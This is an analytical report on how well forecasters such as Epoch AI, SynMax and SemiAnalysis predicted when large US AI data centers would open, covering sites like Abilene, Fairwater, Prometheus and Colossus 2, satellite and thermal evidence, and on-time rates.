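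A filing was a less reliable guide to when building 4 would be running. The building was due by late March 2026, but at that time Epoch still doubted that buildings 3 and 4 were fully running because it saw few parked cars. The Federation of American Scientists warns that vehicles alone are weak evidence, because they show only that staff are probably present. Epoch, however, had the advantage of comparing neighboring buildings in one image.

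Oracle's statements supported the cautious reading. In March the company said two buildings were operational, according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle hits back at Stargate data center cancellation reports*. On April 22 it posted that 200 MW was operational, which still corresponds to two buildings. Epoch AI had expected buildings 3 and 4 to start on April 1. It moved that estimate to late May, allowing one month from Oracle's post. It also reviewed buildings 7 and 8 and moved their estimated start from July to November.

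Even late May was probably too early. Epoch's page still lists buildings 3 and 4 as operational from May 23, but Oracle's *From the Q4 Earnings Call*, published after the company's June 10 results, put deliveries at Abilene at 42% of total capacity. That is about 3.4 of the site's eight equal buildings, and four would be 50%. Later figures support this reading. In September, Oracle reported 75% delivered and 131,000 chips handed over at Abilene during the quarter, according to *Oracle Turns Up The AI Heat With Cloud Infrastructure Boom, Agentic Apps* (Kovar, 2026). At 50,400 chips per building, that is 2.6 buildings, which matches the rise from 42% to 75%.

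Epoch counted buildings 5 and 6 as operational based on Oracle's September call. An image from late July had shown them roofed but still being fitted out. Epoch used the date of the call, September 10, as the date they became operational, although Oracle must have delivered them some time before it announced the total.

Epoch also used a comparison with an earlier building to estimate that buildings 7 and 8 would start running on November 1, 2026. Building 8 looked in March roughly as building 3 had in September, and Epoch reasoned that building 3 had started seven months after that, in April. But Epoch's revised timeline has building 3 starting in late May, eight months after the September image, which would move building 8 to late November. Oracle gave no date for the last two buildings on its September call, so the date for a quarter of Abilene's listed 824 MW comes from this estimate.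 Without those buildings, the campus is below 1 GW of facility power.

### SynMax's range of dates

SynMax uses much less evidence and applies it more uniformly. Its *You Knew Before the Financial Times Did* describes the analysis as purely observational, with no interviews, permits or inside information. The company records when crews clear the land and when the first structure goes up. It then gives an earliest, median and latest date, based on how long the fastest, typical and slowest past projects took from there.

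The examples in that post make it possible to work out the median rule:

| Unit | First structure | Median date | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMH-02-1 | November 13, 2025 | December 31, 2026 | 413 |
| DC01 | March 3, 2026 | April 20, 2027 | 413 |
| CMH-02-2 | March 24, 2026 | May 11, 2027 | 413 |

SynMax evidently added a fixed 413 days to the date of the first structure. For a fourth unit, CLT04, it had only cleared land to work from, and the median date is 639 days after clearing began. The difference, 226 days, is apparently what SynMax allowed between the start of clearing and the first structure.

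The first structure can therefore change a forecast by months. At CMH-02-2, it appeared 31 days after land clearing. The land-clearing rule would have given a median date of November 22, 2027. The structure moved that date to May 11, 2027, more than six months earlier. That change is reasonable if a fast start usually means a fast finish, but a developer can also put up steel quickly and then wait for electrical equipment.

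The benchmark comes from 138 American projects, totaling 9 GW, that were scheduled to open in 2025. SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026) found that the median build was five months shorter than its older baseline. It also found that large campuses took no longer than small sites, which would justify using one figure for buildings of different sizes.

SynMax left extreme delays and Meta's unusually fast tent-like structures out of the median. Excluding a few extremes barely changes a median, but it can make the range too narrow if the latest date is also calculated without them. A building due in 2025 but still unfinished in April 2026 has no completion time to measure, and leaving such buildings out makes typical construction look faster than it is.

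SynMax scores each project every week from 0 (no visible progress) to 2 (significant progress). These scores now shift the expected date within the range, according to SynMax's *The WPI Online Date Is Live*. The company has also tested its ranges on 168 projects.

A fixed rule is easier to score than Epoch's approach and leaves less room for wishful thinking, but it leaves out useful information. When an owner announces that only two buildings are running, a forecaster should use that, as Epoch did in April.

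### Finished, powered and running

The first facility at Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin shows how far apart construction completion, which SynMax forecasts, and operation can be. SynMax's *Thermal Confirms Load at Microsoft's Fairwater MKE04* gives this sequence for 2026:

- **Mid-January:** SynMax marks construction of both halls as complete.
- **April:** Microsoft brings equipment online and runs the startup.
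- **June 23:** Microsoft announces that the facility is fully operational.
- **August 20:** A drone with a thermal camera finds one hall's cooling equipment warm in some sections and cooler in others, which suggests a partial load.

In November 2025, Epoch AI forecast that Fairwater's first phase would be operational in March 2026. The buildings were finished about two months before March, the phase started up about a month after March, and Microsoft's announcement came about three months after March. Anyone scoring the forecast must first decide which of these events counts as becoming operational.

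Power can also be available long before the computing is. Oracle said in June 2026 that 115 MW of power capacity was already available in Shackelford County, Texas, more than a month early, but it expected to begin deliveries to its customer in the first half of 2027. Counting the site as "online" when power was available would give a date at least half a year earlier than waiting for usable chips. Epoch AI notes that companies differ in the same way, with some calling a site operational when it draws power and others when the first computing clusters are online.

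The published dates for Abilene's first two buildings differ by months. The industry database IIR Energy gives July 31, 2025 for both, and Crusoe announced that the first phase was live on September 30. Epoch gives September 26 for Building 1 and December 24, taken from the Texas filing, for Building 2. SynMax's *Vulcan Weekly Research*, from around early December, describes a thermal drone flight that found warm cooling units along the whole of both buildings. Building 2 was therefore under load before Epoch's date, though Epoch was trying to date full operation. SynMax overstates its finding when it calls the heat "definitive evidence" of AI workloads on a particular Nvidia chip. Warm cooling units prove that equipment inside is drawing substantial power, but the information about the chip type came from Crusoe.

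Thermal images are most useful when a building looks finished but outsiders can't tell whether it is running. The industry listing had the first building at Nebius's campus in Vineland, New Jersey, operational from October 2025, but SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* reports that on March 9, 2026 the building looked complete and gave off no heat. In January 2026, SynMax's *Beyond the Visual* found that one building at Red Oak, Texas, was already running more than a month before its listed date, while two others were finished but not yet operating. SynMax's *Muskogee's First Data Hall Is Already Live* reports that satellite images of the site in Muskogee, Oklahoma, had shown only incremental change, but a flight on July 15, 2026 found the first hall running two weeks ahead of its listed date. Because the listed dates aren't always too early, a forecaster who adds a delay to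 every one will sometimes be wrong.

A drone flight costs SynMax's customers only $1,000, but it gives a reading for a single day. A building found running could have started the previous afternoon or months before. Sunlight and building design can also obscure the heat signal. At Fairwater, midday sun warmed the roofs and idle equipment, which reduced the contrast SynMax was looking for. One of the two halls there has its cooling units mounted on the side, with no large surface to read from above, so the drone found no strong heat signal from it, although Microsoft had declared the hall operational.

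Satellites may make such checks more regular. SatVu, which sells thermal satellite images, says they can reveal which of a site's substations and cooling systems are under load. Its HotSat-2 satellite, launched in March 2026, has a resolution of up to 3.5 meters, according to the Federation of American Scientists. At that resolution, an image can distinguish one large cooling bank from another but not individual fans.

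## How often do planned data centers open on the date given?

Between half and three-quarters of data centers due within the next year open on time. Much of that range comes from people counting different things.

About 72% of data centers due within the following four quarters have historically opened on time, according to Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026), which uses schedules from the data company Aterio. Sightline Climate found a similar *base rate* (the share of comparable past projects that opened on time). Of 110 projects due in 2025, 26% were late, according to Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed* (2026). Patrizio's *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (2026) describes the same research and adds that another 10% quietly postponed their opening dates. If the two groups don't overlap, about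 64% opened on time.

SynMax got a lower figure, 50%, when it checked 11 GW of capacity due by the end of June 2026.

One reason for the gap may be the quality of the dates being scored. Aterio takes account of permits, construction status and satellite images in its schedules, which may already exclude some implausible dates. SynMax scored the dates in IIR Energy's database without adjusting them. The difference in units probably explains little of the gap. The 72% is a share of data centers and the 50% is a share of gigawatts, but in SynMax's test, the miss rates by capacity were only slightly higher than those by project.

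Dates further away are less reliable. Goldman Sachs expects about 60% of the capacity due in the next year to open on time, and roughly 50% over two years.

### SynMax's test

SynMax used forecasts as they stood on September 8, 2025, when IIR Energy expected 168 projects, with 11 GW of capacity, to open by June 30, 2026. SynMax compared each of IIR's opening dates (the *stated dates*) with its own earliest and median dates, then checked which projects had opened as stated.

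| Stated date | Projects | Capacity | Projects that missed | Capacity that missed | Average slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before SynMax's earliest date | 12 | 2.2 GW | 92% | 99% | 282 days |
| Between earliest and median | 39 | 3.3 GW | 79% | 79% | 106 days |
| Before the median | 100 | 7.5 GW | 66% | 69% | 192 days |

SynMax calls these percentages "accuracy" or "success" rates, but they are the share of stated dates that were missed, as SynMax had expected. Its reported 79% accuracy for stated dates between its own earliest and median dates means that about 21% of those projects opened on time.

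If a stated date is before SynMax's earliest date, the developer would have to build faster than the fastest comparable project. Eleven of the twelve projects with such dates missed them, and the one that met its date was a facility of only 30 MW. Twelve is a small sample, so even if the projects are independent, a 95% interval for the miss rate runs from about 65% to 99%. On the same assumption, the interval is about 64% to 89% for the 39 projects with stated dates between SynMax's earliest and median dates. The real uncertainty is larger because one developer's projects can all be late for the same reason.

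SynMax gives no rate for stated dates *after* its median, but its totals imply one:

- on time, with a stated date before the median: 7.5 − 5.2 = 2.3 GW
- on time, with a stated date after the median: 5.5 − 2.3 = 3.2 GW
- total capacity with a stated date after the median: 11 − 7.5 = 3.5 GW
- share on time: 3.2 ÷ 3.5 ≈ 91%

So developers met their dates about nine times in ten when those dates were later than SynMax's median. Because the published figures are rounded, the rate could be anywhere from about 77% to 100%. The calculation also assumes that SynMax had a range for every project. These were fairly easy cases, because every project on the list was due by June 30, 2026. SynMax's median in these cases was even earlier, so construction must have been well advanced when SynMax made the forecasts.

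Some of SynMax's numbers are inconsistent. SynMax writes that accuracy at the median is "near 50%, exactly as probability theory predicts", but its table gives 66% of projects and 69% of capacity. The table is closer to what theory predicts, because a stated date exactly at a correct median should fail half the time, and a group of dates all earlier than the median should fail more than half the time.

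The 50% may describe a smaller group. The projects dated before the earliest and those dated between the earliest and the median should together make up all the projects dated before the median. They total 51, but SynMax counts 100. Of the other 49, 24 (49%) missed. SynMax also labels every row "within 90 days" without explaining the phrase, so the extra 49 may be projects whose stated dates fell shortly after the median. Moving them to the later group lowers that group's estimate only from 91% to 87%.

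The 90 days could instead be a grace period, with a project counting as on time if it opened within three months of its stated date. The strict on-time rate would then be below 50%.

SynMax's totals also differ slightly. It reports that 10 GW opened across the market by June 2026, including 5.3 GW from projects added to the database after September. Adding the 5.5 GW from the original list gives 10.8 GW.

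SynMax published the test by June 19, 2026, eleven days before the deadline it used to score projects. The average slips also can't all come from actual openings. A project due on September 8, 2025 that was 282 days late would have opened on June 17, 2026, and one due any later with the same delay couldn't have opened before SynMax published. The averages must therefore rely heavily on revised opening dates, which could slip again.

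SynMax also sells the forecasts it tested, and it chose which past set of forecasts to test. Only its customers can repeat the test, using its platform. The test also doesn't show how often SynMax's own dates were right. A project can miss its stated date, as SynMax expected, and still open a year after SynMax's median forecast date.

The miss rates may not apply to SynMax's current ranges, because in April 2026 SynMax moved its earliest and median dates five months earlier to reflect faster construction in 2025.

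Still, none of these flaws is large enough to explain the gap between miss rates of 79–99% and around 10%. Comparing a stated date with visible construction progress clearly helps to show which dates are likely to be met.

### The 40% finding

On April 16, 2026, the Financial Times used SynMax's data to report that almost 40% of US data center projects were at risk of falling behind schedule. Tom's Hardware described projects due in 2026 that would be more than three months late. SynMax wrote that about 40% of "2026 energy projects" were running behind. All three reports are forecasts, since more than eight months of 2026 remained and many of the projects could not yet have missed their dates.

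The 40% figure is roughly in line with historical base rates, so it is alarming mainly to people who assumed that data centers normally open on schedule. If 40% of projects are more than three months late, 60% are on time or no more than three months late, compared with 50% of capacity in SynMax's own test and 72% of data centers in Goldman Sachs' data.

Of the projects due in 2027, 60% had not begun construction, according to PYMNTS's *Permitting Hurdles and Labor Shortages Threaten AI Data Center Timelines*. SynMax allows 639 days for sites that have only cleared land, so a site where clearing began on April 16, 2026 would have a median opening date in mid-January 2028. Most projects that hadn't started by then would miss 2027 unless crews built unusually fast.

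SynMax published a few individual cases. Three units, DC01, CMH-02-1 and CLT04, had a stated date of June 30, 2026, and SynMax's median dates for them were 294, 184 and 530 days later. But for a fourth unit, CMH-02-2, SynMax's median date was 234 days before the stated date of December 31, 2027.

How late a project is also depends on which stated date the analyst uses. SynMax warns that companies quietly shift their dates, and it now records both the original and current dates. If a developer moves an opening from June to December and then opens in November, the project is five months late by the original date and a month early by the current one.

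Tom's Hardware relays two examples from Texas, both linked to OpenAI. In Shackelford County, a 1.4 GW campus of ten buildings was planned for delivery in the second half of 2026. Images from early April showed six cleared plots, with signs of development on only one. SynMax thought that building might be ready by the end of the year but considered 2027 more realistic. In Milam County, only one building of a 1.2 GW campus was under construction.

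The companies denied that they were late. OpenAI said its build-out was on schedule, and Oracle said each data center it was developing for OpenAI was "moving forward on time". The developer SB Energy said Milam was on pace to be one of the fastest data centers of its kind. Nebius said its projects were on schedule, although the first phase of its New Jersey campus had taken more than twice as long as the developer originally planned.

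Later images of Shackelford support SynMax on the date, but they also show fast progress. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* reports that by September 4, 2026, five buildings had complete roofs, crews appeared to be installing cooling and backup generators at three of them, and foundations were under way for two more. Epoch still listed the campus at 0 MW of IT power. Epoch usually allows 150 days from roof closure to opening, so a building whose roof closed on the day of that image would open in early February 2027, or somewhat sooner if the roof closed earlier. That fits Oracle's June forecast of first deliveries in the first half of 2027.

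Half of the buildings had no structure yet in September, so the full 1.4 GW was clearly out of reach for 2026. Oracle's denial could still be true, because its contract dates aren't public and its schedule may always have included deliveries in 2027.

Milam looks further behind. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam*, as it appeared online in late July 2026, also lists 0 MW, with steel framing and roofing still in progress at the first building. Tom's Hardware gives no opening date for the site, so there is no specific date to score.

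### Sightline's warning and SemiAnalysis's reply

Sightline Climate warned that 30–50% of the capacity planned for 2026 was unlikely to open that year, but the remaining 50–70% of the 16 GW on its list would still be 8 to 11 GW, compared with the nearly 6 GW it counted in 2025. The 2025 total was a record, and a Sightline analyst said 2026 was on track to beat it, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026).

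Sightline Climate's forecast is hard to reconcile with its own count of construction. It found only about 5 GW under way and estimated that construction typically takes 12–18 months. To reach even 8 GW, another 3 GW would have to go from no visible construction to opening in less than a year. Either Sightline expected some very fast building or its count missed projects already under construction.

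Sightline's warning gave a range for the whole world, but it changed as it spread. By April, Bloomberg was reporting that about half of the data centers due in the US in 2026 would be late or canceled, according to Futurism's *Cancel Culture* (2026). Knuhtsen and colleagues complain that within days several outlets had shortened this to half of data centers being canceled.

Sightline's estimate also reappeared in sources that look independent. *The Great AI Infrastructure Buildout* (Ansar, Lezak and Wolf, 2026) mentions an estimate that half of the world's 2026 projects may face delays, citing Sightline. In July, Patrizio attributed the same figures (777 data centers, 190 GW and 30–50%) to Currence, Sightline's new name. Its founders, Zou and Taylor, had announced the name change earlier in *The IPO boom is back, baby!* They also claim that roughly half of announced US capacity will *never*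 get built, which is a much stronger claim than that half will be late.

Knuhtsen and colleagues give several examples of the speculative projects that they think inflate counts like Sightline's:

- **Data City.** Energy Abundance announced a 5 GW campus with 300 MW due in 2026. Satellite images show no physical progress.
- **APR Energy.** In June 2025 the company announced a potential 400 MW campus in Texas, with a first phase in early 2026. It was still looking for developers and customers.
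- **Cloudburst.** Only 50 MW of this 1.2 GW Texas campus was due in 2026, but some public estimates counted all of it.

The Cloudburst mistake alone would add 1.15 GW to a national total. But Knuhtsen and colleagues don't show that any of these projects is on Sightline's list. They infer what the list is like from its totals.

SemiAnalysis expects early-stage projects to open in 2028 or later. It considers a project past the riskiest stage once the developer has at least two of three things: secure land, a defined source of power, and permits.

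The two firms mostly agree about announced projects that have not started construction. Sightline expects many of them to miss their 2026 opening dates, and SemiAnalysis never expected them to open that year. The firms disagree mainly about how much construction is under way. SemiAnalysis has the better case, because Sightline's forecast would require more construction than Sightline counted.

SemiAnalysis's small revisions are much weaker evidence of accuracy. Over six months, it revised its forecast by less than 5% for colocation (buildings that developers lease to tenants) and about 1% for data centers that hyperscalers build themselves. But a forecast can also stay stable because the forecaster isn't updating enough or because errors cancel out. If one 500 MW site slips from 2026 into 2027 and the analyst discovers another 500 MW opening in 2026, the 2026 total doesn't change, even though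 a company that rented space at the first site will get it late.

In SynMax's test, adding up the capacity that IIR listed in September 2025 as opening by June 2026 would have given a forecast of 11 GW. Between 10 and 11 GW opened, which was close to the forecast, but half of the listed capacity was late and projects that weren't on the list made up the difference.

SemiAnalysis also cites forecasts it got right, such as delays at Nebius and at Core Scientific, which was building for the cloud company CoreWeave. These examples don't establish a success rate, because outsiders don't know how many of its forecasts were wrong. In June 2026, SemiAnalysis also said it had correctly predicted that CoreWeave would have 1.7 GW of active power by the end of the year, but that forecast had so far matched only the company's own guidance.

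Oracle's planned campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, will be a better test. Oracle expects to begin deliveries there in the first half of 2027, while SemiAnalysis expects 2029 because of problems with a gas pipeline. The dates are so far apart that the result should be clear.

### How much was due in 2026?

The on-time rate depends heavily on which projects are counted. Analysts' totals for US capacity due in 2026 differ by more than a factor of two. The Register reports that the investment bank Jefferies counted 24 GW, half of it under construction. Jefferies' total is twice Sightline's. SynMax's *2026 Won't Deliver 21 GW of Data Centers. It Will Deliver 14–16* attributes the 21 GW figure to both SemiAnalysis and IIR Energy. When SynMax added up the earliest announcements for 2026, it got over 30 GW from nearly 600 projects.

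| List | Due in the US in 2026 | Under construction or expected | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sightline Climate | 12 GW | 4–5 GW under construction | 33–42% |
| Jefferies | 24 GW | 12 GW under construction | 50% |
| First announcements, from SynMax | Over 30 GW | About 10 GW expected | About 33% |
| IIR Energy | 21 GW | 14–16 GW expected by SynMax | 67–76% |

SynMax's data alone can therefore support a claim that a third, a half or three-quarters of planned capacity will arrive on time. The list of first announcements includes many projects that made little progress. IIR had time to remove or redate many of those by mid-2026, so a larger share of the capacity on its list should arrive on time.

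SynMax's own forecast has been less stable than the company suggests. In its post about 14–16 GW, SynMax says it has made the same forecast since January, but in April it said the likely figure for 2026 was around 10 GW. The April figure may be for something narrower, but an outsider can't tell without dated copies of the forecasts.

The reasoning behind the 14–16 GW figure is plausible. SynMax says that about 2 GW of the 21 GW had not cleared land, and that several more gigawatts would have to open earlier than their median dates. If the 2 GW misses, another 3–5 GW must also miss to bring the total down to 14–16 GW. In SynMax's test, 69% of capacity with stated dates before the median missed those dates, so 4–7 GW with such dates would be enough to produce another 3–5 GW of misses.

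Goldman Sachs gets a similar result. It describes 13.6 GW as "scheduled" for 2026, but the figure seems to include its allowance for delays. It expects 11.5 GW in the last three quarters *after* that allowance, and 2.2 GW opened in the first quarter, for a total of 13.7 GW. If 11.5 GW is 60% of the original schedule, the schedule was about 19 GW for those three quarters and 21 GW for the year. Goldman Sachs and SynMax may therefore be adjusting much the same list for delays, in which case their agreement isn't strong evidence.

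Based on Goldman Sachs' count for the first quarter, the US would need to add 6.3 GW per quarter for the rest of 2026 to reach 21 GW, nearly three times the first-quarter rate. SynMax's range would require about 4 to 4.6 GW per quarter, which is also a sharp acceleration but a smaller one.

SynMax's later post, *You Asked for Our Recipe. Here It Is*, still forecasts less than 21 GW for 2026, but it now blames advanced packaging, a stage in making AI chips, instead of the steps before construction. A chip shortage would delay operation without necessarily delaying construction, so SynMax may also have changed what it is forecasting.

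The final total for 2026 may not show which forecasts were right, because analysts don't agree on how much capacity opened in 2025. Sightline counted nearly 6 GW worldwide. Goldman Sachs gives 8.5 GW for the US alone, and SynMax gives about 11 GW. Sightline tracks only data centers above 50 MW announced since 2024, which probably explains part of the difference. Anyone scoring the 2026 forecasts should use each forecaster's own definition of what counts.

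Some widely quoted figures don't measure lateness. MEED's *Big Tech struggles to deliver data centre promises* (2026) uses GlobalData's construction database to report that 90% of 583 projects announced in 2025 hadn't started construction. It also estimates that an AI data center takes two to three years or more to permit, power and build, so a project in that 90% could be on schedule. The 149 projects announced in 2023 that hadn't started construction are better evidence of delay.

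Ansar and colleagues divide delivered capacity by expected capacity in four markets and get ratios from 38% to 70%. They call the figures illustrative, and none measures how often data centers open on time. For North America, they divide the capacity that opened in 2024 by all capacity under construction, including buildings due later. For Europe's five main markets, they compare nine months of deliveries with a full-year forecast. The ratio for Asia compares capacity delivered in 2024 with the average yearly growth needed to reach a 2030 projection, and the ratio for Europe as a whole mixes figures from different years.

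### Comparison with other construction

An on-time rate for projects due within a year leaves out most of those that developers drop early. Federal Reserve economists Brandsaas, Garcia and colleagues (2025) studied this earlier stage in *Estimating Aggregate Data Center Investment with Project-level Data*, using American construction records from 2003 to 2025. In a sample of 1,711 data center projects with known outcomes, developers abandoned 33% during planning. Earlier research had found a rate of 46% for commercial buildings in general.

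Developers abandoned 30% of the 169 projects worth more than $250 million, about the same rate as for smaller projects. The rate for all data centers varied from about 20% to 45% depending on the year, so the 33% figure is not a constant. The typical project in the sample was very small by current standards, at around $10 million, compared with about $32 billion for Abilene.

If 67% of projects survive planning, and 50–72% of those meet their dates, then roughly 34–48% of newly planned data centers would open as first promised. The true share is probably toward the bottom of that range or below it, because the 50–72% comes from dates less than a year away. This is consistent with SynMax's April forecast that 10 GW would open in 2026, out of more than 30 GW first announced for that year.

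Other large construction projects also have a poor record. In *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, and the journalist Dan Gardner report that only 8.5% of the more than 16,000 projects in Flyvbjerg's database met both their budget and their schedule. The data center rates are six to eight times as high, but the two aren't directly comparable. Flyvbjerg's figure excludes projects that opened on time but over budget. He also uses the schedule set at the decision to build, which may be years before opening, while the data center rates use dates given when many projects were already well into construction.

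Construction times vary so much that even an honest schedule will often be wrong. Brandsaas and colleagues had completion times for 48 data centers worth more than $250 million each. The median was 18 months from start to completion, but one in ten took 35 months or longer. A developer who schedules every large project to take the median time will be late on about half of them. The large projects took about 20 months on average, compared with nine for data centers of all sizes. SynMax, by contrast, found that large campuses take no longer to build than small sites, but hyperscale campuses made up 94% of its sample, so it had few small sites for comparison.

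## Did the first gigawatt data centers arrive when analysts said they would?

None of the five sites that Epoch AI expected to reach 1 GW of facility power in 2026 did so in the month it forecast. By the end of November, New Carlisle had reached 1 GW about two months late, and Colossus 2 about four months late. Abilene had probably reached it too, about three months late. Microsoft's campus in Fayetteville, Georgia, and Meta's Prometheus campus in Ohio were still below 1 GW.

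The table converts Epoch's later estimates of IT power into facility power, using both of Epoch's default values for peak PUE. For each site, the first row shows estimated capacity at the end of the forecast month. The second row shows the first estimate above 1 GW, or the latest estimate if none was above 1 GW.

| Site | Forecast | Date in 2026 | IT power | Facility power at PUE 1.2 | Facility power at PUE 1.4 |
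|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January | January 31 | 626 MW | 751 MW | 876 MW |
| | | March 23 | 910 MW | 1,092 MW | 1,274 MW |
| Colossus 2 | February | February 28 | 239 MW | 287 MW | 335 MW |
| | | June 15 | 946 MW | 1,135 MW | 1,324 MW |
| Fayetteville | March, borderline | March 31 | 321 MW | 385 MW | 449 MW |
| | | June 14 | 636 MW | 763 MW | 890 MW |
| Prometheus | May | May 31 | 368 MW | 442 MW | 515 MW |
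| | | November 30 | 676 MW | 811 MW | 946 MW |
| Abilene | July | July 31 | 412 MW | 494 MW | 577 MW |
| | | November 1 | 824 MW | 989 MW | 1,154 MW |

A site needs 833 MW of IT power to reach 1 GW at a peak PUE of 1.2, or 714 MW at 1.4. New Carlisle and Colossus 2 reach 1 GW at either value. Abilene probably does too, since it needs a peak PUE of just over 1.21. In its forecast, Epoch described a ratio of total power to IT power of about 1.3 as typical, which would put Abilene at 1,071 MW.

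Epoch made these forecasts on November 4, 2025, when some of the dates were less than four months away. Measured against the time that was left, the slips are large:

| Site | Days from forecast to end of forecast month | Days from forecast to crossing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | 88 | 139 | 1.6 |
| Colossus 2 | 116 | 223 | 1.9 |
| Abilene | 269 | 362 | 1.3 |

If the months Epoch forecast were its median estimates, each site had about a 50% chance of meeting its month, and the chance of all five missing would be about 3% if the sites were independent. The real chance is higher because a shortage of chips or gas turbines can delay several sites at once. Five related cases are enough to suspect that the dates Epoch gave in late 2025 were too early, but not to measure by how much. Epoch said only that the sites would "likely" cross one gigawatt during 2026, and by that looser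 standard it was right about three of the five.

Epoch AI was much better at predicting the sites than the dates. The five largest data centers by IT power in its late-November 2026 figures are the same five it named a year earlier. Fayetteville ranks fifth, so any site outside the top five in the database would have needed a peak PUE above 1.4 to pass 1 GW.

The five sites' combined capacity also arrived later than forecast. If each site had exceeded 1 GW by the end of July, together they would have had at least 5 GW of facility power. Epoch's estimates for that date add up to 3.3 GW of IT power, or 3.9 to 4.6 GW of facility power. The total was above 5 GW by the end of November because New Carlisle and Colossus 2 had grown well past 1 GW.

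### How firm are the crossing dates?

The evidence that sites were late is better than the evidence for when they crossed.

The Abilene campus can't have reached 1 GW in July, because the 618 MW that Oracle had delivered by September amounts to only 865 MW of facility power, even at a peak PUE of 1.4. The November 1 crossing date is less certain, because Epoch AI extrapolated it from an earlier building.

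Epoch seems to add a planned expansion to a site's current capacity when the expected date arrives, whether or not it has new evidence. It last updated its Abilene page on November 1, the day it expected the last two buildings to open, and its newest source for them is Oracle's September call. It also updated its New Carlisle page on October 19, the expected date for the two newest buildings there. Scoring Epoch's forecasts against its current figures may therefore mean comparing an old forecast with a newer one.

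The January date for New Carlisle can't be right, because the generators at buildings 12–16 were still unfinished in February. Without those buildings, the campus had only 751 MW of facility power at a peak PUE of 1.2. Epoch AI evidently uses that PUE for this site, since it lists 1,925 MW of IT power for an expansion permit that suggests 2.3 GW of facility power. The March date comes from comparison with earlier buildings.

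The estimated size could be wrong too. Given Epoch's usual margin of error (within a factor of 1.4, 80% of the time), there was about a 63% chance that New Carlisle had passed 1 GW in March, rising to about 80% with the two newest buildings. Comparing the forecast with the outcome can't reveal such an error, because both depend on Epoch's estimate of each building's size.

Epoch's dates can also be too late. Epoch AI warns that its estimates jump when new evidence arrives, so a site may already be well past 1 GW when Epoch first records it at that level. Its estimate for Colossus 2 rose from 490 MW of IT power on April 6 to 946 MW on June 15. If capacity grew evenly between those dates, the site passed 1 GW of total power around May 10 at a peak PUE of 1.4, or around May 29 at 1.2. That would make it about two and a half to three months late instead of three and a half.

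### The two sites that fell short

Fayetteville missed the 1 GW forecast mainly because the campus is too small. According to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*, two of its four buildings were running at the end of March 2026. The other two started in mid-June, and Epoch projects no further growth. With 636 MW of IT power, the campus would need a peak PUE of 1.57 to reach 1 GW. At Epoch's default PUE values, a 1 GW site would have at least 714 MW of IT power, so Epoch must have expected a larger campus, a less efficient one, or both.

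Fayetteville could still have crossed one gigawatt if Epoch's estimate is too low. Assuming the same margin of error as for New Carlisle, the chance is about 15% at a peak PUE of 1.2 and 33% at 1.4. Two more buildings are under construction on the campus, but Epoch doesn't know whether Microsoft will be the tenant.

Prometheus was much further behind. The campus is a mix of weatherproof tents, leased buildings and conventional data centers spread across a business park. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* estimates that it had 76 MW of IT power in mid-October 2025, three weeks before the forecast. To reach 1 GW by May, it would have had to grow nine- to elevenfold in about seven months.

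Epoch now expects Prometheus to have 740 MW of IT power in January 2027 and 868 MW in July 2027. The site would therefore reach 1 GW of total power by January if its peak PUE is 1.4, or by July if it is 1.2. If those dates hold, it will reach 1 GW roughly 7 to 14 months late.

This forecast would have scored better in mid-2026, because Epoch AI has since lowered its estimates for dates that had already passed by then. The table compares Epoch's current estimates with a set from around June 2026, both in H100-equivalents.

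| Date in 2026 | Epoch's figure around June | Epoch's figure in October |
|---|---|---|
| January 18 | 410,000 | 419,000 |
| March 12 | 490,000 | 419,000 |
| May 28 | 760,000 | 419,000 |
| August 31 | 840,000 (forecast) | 536,000 |
| October 1 | 1.0 million (forecast) | 536,000 |

The revision cut the figure for late May by 45% and removed two instances where Epoch had listed Prometheus as the largest AI data center by computing capacity. At the site's current ratio of about 1,140 H100-equivalents per megawatt, Prometheus would have passed 1 GW under the older figures by late August at a peak PUE of 1.4, or by October 1 at 1.2. That would have been three to four months late, much like the other sites.

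The tents account for much of the difference. In May, five of them looked structurally complete, but Epoch now judges that they weren't running, partly because of continuing work at the gas power plant next to them.

The evidence for August is unusually good. Infrared drone video from August 31 suggests that 138.8 MW of that plant's 200 MW of rated turbine capacity (69%) was running. The roof vents were bright on four of the six tents beside it (67%). The November figure of 676 MW is weaker because it assumes this plant and a second one farther north were fully operational by then. In early September, the northern plant's turbines were in place but not running.

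Epoch's estimate of the campus's final size has changed much less. It now projects 1.16 million H100-equivalents, close to the 1.2 million it had projected before an industry expert's correction in April. But it doesn't expect the campus to reach that size until July 2028.

### The dispute over Colossus 2

Analysts were counting chillers at Colossus 2 before Epoch AI published its forecast. In the SemiAnalysis article *xAI's Colossus 2*, Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025) counted 119 air-cooled chillers by August 22, 2025. They estimated the cooling capacity at about 200 MW, enough for roughly 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* gives almost the same figures for September 8, with 121 chillers and 200 MW.

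Epoch's forecast of 1 GW in February 2026 seems to have followed xAI's own schedule. In its launch post, Epoch reported that xAI projected 12 months from the start of construction to 1 GW, and crews had begun clearing land on February 28, 2025. Epoch later estimated that it took about fifteen and a half months. That is still very fast, but of the three sites that reached 1 GW, this one had the most ambitious schedule and missed its forecast date by the most.

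In January 2026, Elon Musk posted on X that Colossus 2 was operational and was the world's first gigawatt training cluster, Teslarati reported. He also said it would grow to 1.5 GW in April.

Epoch replied in a January 19 post that the site couldn't cool its planned 550,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips at full power, even in winter. It estimated the cooling capacity at only about 350 MW, according to Tom's Hardware. By then, Epoch had moved its own forecast for when the site would reach 1 GW from February to May.

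**SpaceX's figures.** SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026 and described the site to investors when it prepared to sell shares to the public. SpaceX's *S-1/A* (2026), an amended version of its prospectus from June, gives chip counts and "compute power" for three stages:

| Stage | Chips | Compute power | Status in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First cluster | About 110,000 GB200 | About 210 MW | Online |
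| Second cluster | 110,000 GB300 | 220 MW | Online |
| Next phase | At least 220,000 GB300 | Over 400 MW | Not yet fully operational |

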